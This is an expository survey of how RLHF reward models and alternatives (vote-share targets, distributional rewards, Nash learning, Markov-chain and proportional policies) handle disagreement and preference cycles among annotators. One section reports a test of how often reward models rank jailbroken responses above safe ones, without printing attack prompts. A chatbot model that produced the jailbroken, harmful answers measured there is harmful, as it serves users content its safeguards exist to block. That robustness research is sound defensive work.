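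Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Failing an axiom is therefore not enough to reject a method, but it is a reason to choose the rule deliberately. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct loss functions whose best fits match different classical voting rules, so that engineers can pick a rule by picking a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that engineers could also learn the vote share for each pair of options and apply a rule afterwards. These shares are enough for the Copeland rule but not for plurality, which counts only first choices. For example, if one voter ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, but A has a first-place vote only in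 the second case.

The comparison with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related outputs and changes while people are still voting. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward must extend to prompts and people absent from the preference data. Theorems that assume a complete table of votes therefore describe the best case for a fitted reward, and a reward model trained on sparse data may depart from the Borda count in ways that cannot be predicted from any voting rule.

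Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that a few developers make most of the important decisions before anyone votes. They want affected people to have a say in which labels to collect, where to collect them and what the system should optimise. The 60/40 example supports their concern, since an engineer can determine which option wins by choosing how often to ask about A and B.

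## The view that the split of votes should be kept

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer response A to response B. Everyone may find the two almost equally good and have a 60% chance of picking A, or 60 people may strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same reward gap in both cases, ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 in favor of A. If the starting model writes both responses equally often, a policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 will then write A about 58 times as often as B. This is harmless if people are nearly indifferent, but if they are divided, 40 of them will almost always get the answer they dislike.

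Some researchers conclude that training should keep disagreement instead of averaging it away. To do that, they have to distinguish it from indifference. If each person votes only once on a pair, a 60–40 split could come from either, however many people vote. A second vote from each person would help. If everyone is nearly indifferent, with a 60% chance of choosing the more popular option, and has forgotten their first answer, their two votes will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If people instead have fixed but opposing preferences, their two votes will always match. Without repeated votes, researchers need other data or an extra assumption to tell the two cases apart.

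### Why annotators disagree

The case for keeping the split is weak if most disagreement comes from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators judged one response significantly better while others judged the other significantly better.

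The researchers drew up a list of causes of split votes from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
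| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both responses fit a reasonable reading of the request, so an annotator who prefers the first has not made a mistake.

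Only the last row of the table looks much like noise, because an annotator may have missed an error. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and their labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). But setting aside every pair with an error still leaves at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

### Vote shares as targets

The simplest remedy is to train on the vote share. The target reward gap for a 7–3 vote is then ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, but the target for a 10–0 vote is still infinite unless engineers smooth the shares. One way to smooth them is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which gives a gap of ln(8/4) ≈ 0.69 for the 7–3 vote and ln(11/1) ≈ 2.40 for the 10–0 vote.

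Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models on MultiPref, using either vote shares or majority labels. The majority-label model did better on RewardBench, picking the better response 75.9% of the time against 71.7%. On PPE-P, another benchmark of preference pairs, the share-trained model did better, with 59.3% against 57.1%, and its probabilities were much more accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.236, compared with 0.295 for the majority-label model. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model's score.

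However, the share of votes can't distinguish the two populations in the opening example. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, which is also how it represents indifference.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the rewards an ordinary reward model gives two responses poorly predicts whether annotators disagreed about them. They measured how often a pair with split votes had a smaller gap than a pair without. Guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every vote scored 0.438 and 0.489.

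This is surprising because a model trained on every vote should ideally predict the vote share. One likely reason is that the network must predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, after training on only a few votes per pair. Another is that gaps are also small for pairs everyone finds equally good.

### Using the share as a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the vote share to decide how much a pair should count. The method modifies DPO, which trains the policy directly on votes. If s is the share for the preferred response, the loss on a pair is

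−log σ((2s − 1) × reward gap),

where the gap is the one implied by the policy. The multiplier 2s − 1 is 1 for a 10–0 vote, 0.4 for a 7–3 vote and 0 for a 5–5 vote. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which a weighted geometric average of the two responses' probabilities replaces each one.

The table shows how strongly one training step on a 7–3 pair widens the gap. A negative number means that it narrows the gap.

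| Current gap | Majority label | Vote share as target | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

For a 7–3 vote, training on the share stops widening the reward gap at 0.85, where the predicted probability is 70%. Geometric averaging starts equally gently but never stops widening the gap, so a 7–3 vote counts as weaker evidence for the same conclusion as a 10–0 vote. A 5–5 vote has no effect on training. The paper justifies this by taking an even split as a sign that the two responses are equally good, which is the assumption in dispute.

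The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on summaries, conversations and everyday plans. For the plans, a larger PaLM 2 model preferred the geometric-average policy's output to its own output 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for ordinary DPO and 76.0% for DPO trained on shares. Yet the share-trained model was the best of the three at predicting preferences on unfamiliar pairs. The researchers' explanation is that matching the shares reproduces the spread of the preference data, but a policy that always writes its most probable answer depends only on the distribution's peak, which may be in the wrong place.

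These shares came from the larger PaLM 2 model, not from human votes. Each share was the model's probability of choosing one response over the other, and the same model also judged the results. A probability of 0.5 from a single judge does suggest indifference, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an even split comes from two opposed groups.

### A mean and a spread for each response

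The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a range of rewards. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats a vote as a comparison of two random draws. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each response. A second version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

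A response's results against different opponents contain information about its spread, because a larger spread brings its results closer to even against all of them. Suppose two responses both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. Each faces a weaker opponent with a mean of −1 and a stronger one with a mean of +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first response wins 92% of votes against the weaker opponent and 8% against the stronger one, while the second wins 63% and 37%.

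But a response that people find hard to judge would produce the same pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count errors in judgment as hidden context, so a large spread can come from either real disagreement or unreliable judgment.

#### Mixed goals and jailbreaks

They tested the method on Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, measuring what share of the variation in reward came from differences between responses' means rather than the spread within each response. For the mean-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, it also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. The method therefore detected missing information in the combined data without any record of the two goals.

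The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. For each prompt, the reward models scored a safe response and a jailbroken one. In the rows marked "cautious", the researchers ranked responses by the reward at the bottom 1% of the fitted range instead of by the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the jailbroken response | Picked the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
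|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking. Modelling the spread did not help by itself, since jailbroken responses came first more often under both new models than under the ordinary model when responses were ranked by their means. Suppose a jailbroken answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bottom 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. That puts the cutoff at −3.7 for the jailbroken answer and −2.3 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher.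 The researchers tested only the reward models' rankings and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

This kind of caution penalises any divisive response, including ones a developer should want. In the earlier Pell Grant example, where 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility and 20% gain 20, mentioning the grant has a mean utility of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 8.4. A normal distribution with those values puts the bottom 1% at about −16, although nobody loses more than 1 unit. A perfect categorical model would put it at −1, which is still below the 0 for leaving the grant out. Under either model, a cautious ranking would therefore favour leaving the grant out, and the students who need it would not be told about it.

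#### Fixing the scale

Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone can't determine the size of the spreads. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The two populations in the opening example can differ in this way. In the next table, A beats B 60–40 in both populations, but A's average lead over B is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first, and both numbers are six times as large in the second.

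Zhang and colleagues use ties and grades of preference to set the scale of the rewards. In their model, a person reports a tie if the rewards she gives the two options differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more.

| Answer | Nearly indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | under 1% | 40% |
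| A slightly better | 22% | 13% |
| Tie | 67% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 10% | 11% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 23% |

The two populations look identical in plain votes but very different in graded votes. Zhang and colleagues also account for people judging similar responses similarly. They assume that the rewards of two responses are more strongly correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie.

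Their model scored 0.615 at detecting split pairs in MultiPref and 0.582 in HelpSteer2. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, trained on the same annotations without ties or grades, scored 0.549 and 0.573 and was also much worse at predicting which response people preferred. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings did best on that dataset, with 0.648. These models improve on ones that did no better than guessing, but a developer who used them to flag divisive responses would still make many mistakes.

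Fang and colleagues fix the scale with separate labels, which they call anchors. Each response has one label for whether its reward exceeds a low threshold and another for whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response's reward has an 84% chance of exceeding −1 and a 16% chance of exceeding 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

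Without anchors, a mean-and-spread model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With anchors, accuracy on RewardBench after training on MultiPref rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the anchors. The gain was smaller elsewhere. On PPE-P, the variant with anchors from the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, while the ordinary model trained on vote shares scored 59.3%.

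The anchors in these experiments came from other AI models, either an existing reward model or an AI judge. They therefore added a second source of information about the quality of each response, which could explain much of the gain in accuracy even if the fitted spreads were wrong. They also don't directly measure how much people disagree. Asking several people whether each response is good, acceptable or bad would test the idea better.

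### Recording who voted

The most informative record includes who cast each vote. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer needs to know about voters to train a single policy on average reward. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function. For their main results, they assume each type votes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

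They choose the average partly because votes determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. A method of combining the types should rank responses in the same order whatever those constants are. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type fails this test, because adding a constant to one type's reward can change which type is worst off. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass, and the average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

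A fit to anonymous votes can miss the best average. In an example from the paper, three equally common types judge summaries:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that average utility can't, in general, be inferred from anonymous votes, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of noisy choice.

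#### Linking two votes

Disagreement pulls the vote share towards 50%, so a fit to the share underestimates the average reward gap. Suppose half the voters have a gap of 3 between two responses and half have a gap of 1. If every voter had the average gap of 2, the share would be 88%, but the actual share is 84%. If the gaps are 6 and −2, the average is still 2 but the share falls to 56%, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of only 0.23.

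Shirali and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to DPO that depends on how much the reward gap varies between types. To estimate this variance, they only need to know which votes came from the same person, and those votes can be on different questions. They train a separate network to predict pairs of votes by one person, then use it to estimate the chance that someone would choose A over B twice. In the opening example, this chance is 0.36 if people are nearly indifferent and 0.60 if they are divided. Subtracting 0.6² leaves 0 and 0.24, the variances in people's chances of choosing A in the two cases. Dividing each by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives the approximate variance in the reward gap.

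The correction is accurate only when types differ modestly. With gaps of 3 and 1, it predicts the share to within 0.1 percentage points, but with gaps of 6 and −2, it predicts 24% when the true share is 56%. In a small simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The corrected version came closer to the ideal policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theoretical recommendation.

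#### A vote from every type

Shirali and colleagues show that if one person of each type votes on every pair, a modified DPO loss finds the policy with the best average reward, given enough data. However, the loss uses only the pairs on which every type agrees.

When independent votes all agree, their odds multiply. Suppose three types of voter choose A over B with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%. All three choose A 22.4% of the time and all three choose B 3.6% of the time, so the odds of A among unanimous votes are 6.2 to 1. The logarithm of these odds, 1.83, is exactly the sum of the three reward gaps, so a third of it is the average gap.

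In this example, the method discards the 74% of panels that are not unanimous. If ten types each had a 50% chance of choosing either response, only one panel in 512 would be unanimous. The researchers prove that ignoring every split panel is unavoidable with more than three types. This result applies to any loss that trains the policy directly, reliably finds the best average, and depends on the two responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the starting model.

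They tested the method by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three simulated types of voter, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implied reward agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. They built the training set by redrawing the three votes on each pair until all three agreed. The comparison excludes the cost of the extra votes, which would be the main expense with real people.

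Developers can use every vote by training a separate reward model for each type of voter, averaging the models' rewards and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This requires enough votes from each type and a record of each voter's type.

Even with complete records, these methods must infer how much people care from how consistently each type votes. A student who always votes against mentioning the Pell Grant because the mention slightly annoys her appears to care as much as one who always votes for it because she needs the money. An average of the fitted rewards can still give too little weight to people with more at stake.

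### Few votes, errors and a single answer

Small panels are a serious practical problem for all these methods. If the true split is 60–40, a panel of four will be unanimous 16% of the time and will have a majority for the less popular response 18% of the time. A share of 0.75 from such a panel is weak evidence about the population, and the single vote usually collected per pair is even weaker evidence.

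Even a noisy vote share may be better to train on than a majority label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested small panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph from a larger set of human labels. With five votes, training on shares gave an average loss of 0.586, compared with 0.728 for majority labels in their main experiment, which used all the votes. Training on one vote per pass, cycling through the five, lowered the loss to 0.565. This method did better than shares at every panel size, but each figure averages only five runs, and none of the differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results from labelling photographs also may not apply to disagreements about taste.

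Some disagreement is error. If 30% of annotators miss a false statement, a vote share trains the reward model to treat the false answer as nearly as good as the true one, so a majority label would be better. This may be why majority labels from MultiPref did well on RewardBench, where each pair has a known better response, although vote shares did better when the training data came from HelpSteer3. Records of who voted could help identify annotator errors, because someone who is often wrong on factual questions is probably careless. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cite work going back to Dawid and Skene (1979) that estimates each annotator's reliability along with the correct labels.

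The last objection is that a chatbot must give one answer, so somebody has to resolve the disagreement eventually. But if the system knows who is asking, it can give different people different answers. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Keeping the split also lets developers treat divisive requests differently. For example, if a request is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask what the user means or answer several interpretations.

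Current evaluations may discourage such answers. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner on 73.8% of split pairs in MultiPref, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. They also used a model of annotators' ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In six ambiguous cases where one chatbot asked for clarification and others answered directly, the one that asked lost five times.

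## The view that one reward function cannot represent the preferences

Suppose a population has three groups of equal size. One group ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Ten people from each group vote on every pair.

| Pair | Actual votes | Groups that chose the winner | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20–10 | ABC and CAB | 15–15 |
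| B and C | 20–10 | ABC and BCA | 15–15 |
| C and A | 20–10 | BCA and CAB | 15–15 |

The majority preferences form a cycle, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

Each response wins 30 of its 60 votes. A Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's expected wins to its actual wins, so it gives all three the same reward. Its loss is 0.69 per vote, no better than guessing, while a model that predicted the true vote shares would have a loss of 0.64. A policy trained on these rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, stays at the starting model.

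A different loss function would not solve the problem, because no reward function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, as agreeing with the majority on every pair would require. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied and there is no cycle, some reward function agrees with every majority. Such a reward function exists for the earlier 60/40 population, although the Bradley-Terry fit does not find it.

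Some researchers therefore train the policy from the table of pairwise vote shares, without first reducing it to scores.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. It trains on the same votes as a reward model, with the same cross-entropy loss, but its predictions do not have to come from a separate score for each response.

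With enough votes and a flexible enough network, a preference model's best prediction for each pair is the pair's vote share, no matter how often engineers ask about it. But the order of Bradley-Terry rewards can depend on which pairs they ask about most. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that engineers could keep a preference model and add to it as the policy changes, but would have to refit a reward model. With limited data, a preference model will still be less accurate on kinds of pairs that are rare in training.

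The next step is a game between two policies. Both write a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. The payoffs always add up to one. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)],

where P(π beats π′) is the average of the preference model's predictions over the responses the two policies write. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. Because both players have the same options and payoffs, no opponent can beat it more than half the time. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

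To solve the game for the cycle, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c.

| Opponent | The policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always writes A | 1/2 + (c − b)/6 |
| Always writes B | 1/2 + (a − c)/6 |
| Always writes C | 1/2 + (b − a)/6 |

The policy avoids losing to all three opponents only if c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a, so all three probabilities must be 1/3. An opponent that mixes its responses does no better against this policy, since the win rate against it is an average of the three in the table. Any other policy loses to at least one of the three opponents. For example, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C, and a policy that writes A and B equally often wins only 42% of the time against one that always writes A.

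The equal mix gives each person her favourite response a third of the time and her least favourite a third of the time. If the policy always wrote A, one group would always get its favourite and another would always get its least favourite. The equal mix spreads the disappointment more evenly, but people's average ranking of the response they receive is the same under both policies.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose the ABC group grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each. A now wins slightly more comparisons than B or C, so a policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry reward always writes A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy barely changes, writing A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

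This stability depends on there being no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other by majority. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner and otherwise always produces the winner. In the 60/40 population it would always produce A, the last choice of 40% of people.

#### Training the Nash policy

Munos and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from the starting model, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose noisily.

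The Nash policy can differ from the RLHF policy even for the symmetric cycle. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. RLHF does not change these probabilities because the rewards are equal. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the Nash policy writes A about 63% of the time, B 7% and C 30%. C becomes more likely because it beats A, the response that the starting model writes most often.

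Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward. If a policy repeatedly learns to beat its current self, it can cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Many older methods solve this by averaging all the past policies, but storing that many language models takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues instead train the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model, using an algorithm called Nash-MD. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game at a rate proportional to one over the number of steps. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate probability for every response and that the preference probabilities are exact.

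The researchers tested a neural-network version on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from the best of six Nash-MD settings to those of an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against its current self won 48.9% of comparisons with the RLHF policy. One trained only to beat the starting model won 94.3% against that model but just 14.8% against the RLHF policy, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. The researchers present the experiment as showing that the method can be applied to language models. They say it doesn't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

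#### Win rates and average rewards

A high win rate and a high average reward are different goals, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose rewards are 0, ln 9 and ln 2. A policy free to write any of them should always write Y under either goal. Suppose instead that the policy must write X twice as often as Y. Writing X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third gives an average reward of 0.73, while always writing Z gives 0.69. Yet people would prefer Z to the mixture's responses 50.5% of the time. Y's large reward counts in full toward the average, but each comparison counts as at most one win, however large the reward. Limits on the policy, such as a penalty, can therefore make RLHF and Nash learning produce different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle.

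### A Markov chain built from preferences

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (June 2026), Koriyama and Liang proposed a method that does not use an opponent. It uses a Markov chain, a random process in which the next response depends only on the current one. The chain starts with a response from the starting model and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one.

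For each current response x, the probability of moving to y is proportional to

exp(U(x, y)) × π_start(y),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, and π_start(y) is the starting model's probability of y. One choice for U is the logarithm of the odds that people choose y over x, so that exp(U) is the odds themselves. In the cycle, the odds of C over A are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over A are 1 to 2, while staying at A has a weight of 1. If the starting model writes all three responses equally often, the chain moves from A to C four times in seven.

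| Current response | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| B | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| C | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The chain's long-run distribution is the share of time the chain spends on each response, and the trained policy should produce responses with these probabilities. In this example, each response again has probability 1/3. A response tends to get a high probability if people prefer it to responses that the chain visits often. Koriyama and Liang took the idea from older ranking methods, including the one behind Google's original search engine.

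They prove that the chain always settles into one long-run distribution, wherever it starts. It converges faster the closer U is to a difference between two scores. For the cycle, by their bound, each step reduces the remaining distance to that distribution by at least 31%, so less than 3% is left after ten steps.

If U is exactly a difference between scores, the chain gives the same policy as RLHF. In the earlier worked example, where A, B and C had strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the chain moves to them with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 whatever the current response is, so it reaches its long-run distribution in one step. RLHF with a penalty weight of 1 and the same starting model gives the same probabilities.

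Koriyama and Liang suggest that a chatbot could also use the chain during a conversation, offering a new response each time the user rejects one. Suppose a user in the ABC group keeps asking until she gets A. She needs three responses on average if the chatbot draws at random from the equal mix, and two if it always moves to the response that beats the current one. But drawing at random without repeats also takes two on average, so this small example gives little support for the chain.

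The evidence so far is almost entirely mathematical. The researchers simulated 20 responses and found that the chain and Nash learning gave nearly identical results, but they did not train a language model. Training one would require a practical way to sample a new response given the current one, which they leave to future work.

### Matching the sizes of groups

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that a policy trained by either reward maximisation or Nash learning, without a penalty, always writes the preferred of two responses, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The paper proposes that a policy should instead write each response about as often as people rank it first.

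Pairwise votes limit how many people can rank each response first, even though they don't record first choices. Everyone who ranks A first will choose A in every comparison that includes it, so the share of people who rank A first cannot exceed A's lowest vote share against any other response. In the cycle, each response's lowest share is 1/3. These three limits add up to one, so exactly a third of the population must rank each response first.

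The limits on group sizes usually add up to more than one, so the sizes remain uncertain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes two populations with the same pairwise votes. In the first, a third of people rank the responses ABC, a third BAC and a third CAB. In the second, two-thirds rank them ABC and one-third CBA. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one.

| Response | First choices in one population | First choices in the other | Upper limit | Proposed policy |
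|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The policy produces each response with probability proportional to its upper limit. The limits add up to 4/3, so every group gets at least three-quarters of its proportional share in either population. The guarantee weakens as the limits grow looser, and no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every case, where M is the number of responses.

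The policy also limits the gains from dishonest voting. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its other preferences. For a group of 20%, the limit is 60%, which is still three times its share of the population.

The researchers tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. They measured how often people preferred a film chosen by a policy to one chosen at random. They also divided each film's probability under the policy by the share of people who ranked it first, and recorded the lowest ratio.

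| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio of probability to first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 59.9% | 0.49 |

An adjustable setting makes the policy favour the response with the highest limit, which is always the Condorcet winner if there is one. Raising the setting increased the win rate to 77.8% and lowered the ratio to 0. The paper proves that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose the Condorcet winner.

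They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5, on simulated votes. With ten colours as the possible answers, the lowest ratio was 0.09, compared with 0 for DPO, and the win rate against the original model fell from 85.7% to 61.6%. On more realistic prompts, with simulated groups of 80% and 20%, the differences were smaller. When the groups disagreed about whether answers should be friendly, the ratio was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, and the win rates were 84.0% and 84.8%. GPT-4.1 classified which group each answer suited, which added noise to these measurements.

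Proportionality, like training on vote shares, works better for questions of taste than questions of fact, because a policy that matches the votes also reproduces the voters' mistakes.

### What is lost without a reward

A reward model can score a response without comparing it to others. Picking the best of 16 responses then takes 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 predictions and may end in a cycle with no winner. Engineers can score a response by its win rate against a fixed set of others, but the score depends on the chosen set.

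Training also becomes more complicated, because a reward model gives the policy a fixed target, while in Nash learning the target changes with the opponent. Nash learning needs extra steps to converge quickly, which Koriyama and Liang think reflects a difficulty in the problem itself.

The policy also no longer comes from inverse reinforcement learning, because the method doesn't infer a reward that would explain the votes. Rewards fitted to the votes on A against B and B against C also predict the vote on A against C, but an unrestricted table of vote shares gives no prediction for that pair until people vote on it. For 100 responses, the table has 4,950 separate vote shares, compared with 99 independent reward differences. A neural network can fill in missing pairs by generalising from similar ones, but it doesn't assume that people are pursuing a goal.

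However, the cycle rules out only a single reward function for the whole population. Individuals may still have utilities. A separate reward function for each of the three groups would represent everyone's preferences perfectly, and engineers could infer all three if they knew who cast each vote.

### When one reward may be enough

A defender of ordinary RLHF can reply that a reward function only has to be accurate enough to train a good policy. Cycles among poor responses do no harm if the best response is clear. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. No reward function can match every majority preference in this example, but a policy trained by Nash learning always produces the fourth response, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of votes on every pair also ranks it first.

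Weak cycles also make little difference to the policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the preferences are close to differences between scores, the Markov chain and Nash learning both give nearly the same policy as RLHF with a suitable reward, namely each response's average advantage over responses from the starting model. In the film experiment, unpenalised RLHF had a slightly higher win rate against random films than Nash learning.

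Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are too common to ignore. They prove that if a fixed number of people each rank the responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are moderately more popular than others. But their random rankings follow the Plackett-Luce formula, under which the vote shares of the whole population fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Unless responses are equally popular, asking enough people would therefore remove the cycles. The theorem is weak evidence of cycles in a large population, and only data from real voters can show how common they are.

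## Whether human comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model

Each assumption of the Bradley-Terry model makes a prediction that vote counts could contradict.

| Assumption | What the model predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A beats B 20–10 and B beats C 20–10, A beats C 24–6 | C beats A, or A's win is much narrower |
| Independence from other options | If 60 people split 30–30 between A and B, adding a near-copy of B to the choice gives 20, 20 and 20 | 30 for A and 15 for each version of B |
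| Logistic noise | Votes for the worse option almost disappear as the gap in quality grows | A steady share of such votes, say 5%, however large the gap |
| Clips judged by total reward | Two clips with equal rewards split the votes evenly | A clear majority for one of them |

Thirty votes on a pair are rarely enough to test whether the Bradley-Terry model holds. If it predicts 24 wins, a result of 20–10 is less than two standard deviations away. Most RLHF datasets have only one vote per pair, so much of the evidence comes from psychology experiments and from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Some pairs of language models on Arena have thousands of votes.

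### Cycles

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the multiplication rule for odds in a form that covers any number of options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if options are arranged in a circle, the log-odds of each one beating the next must sum to zero. For three responses that beat one another 20–10 in a cycle, the sum is instead 3 ln 2, or about 2.1.

Arena votes fail this test by more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model fits them exactly. But Arena pools votes from many people on many prompts, and either kind of pooling could cause the failure.

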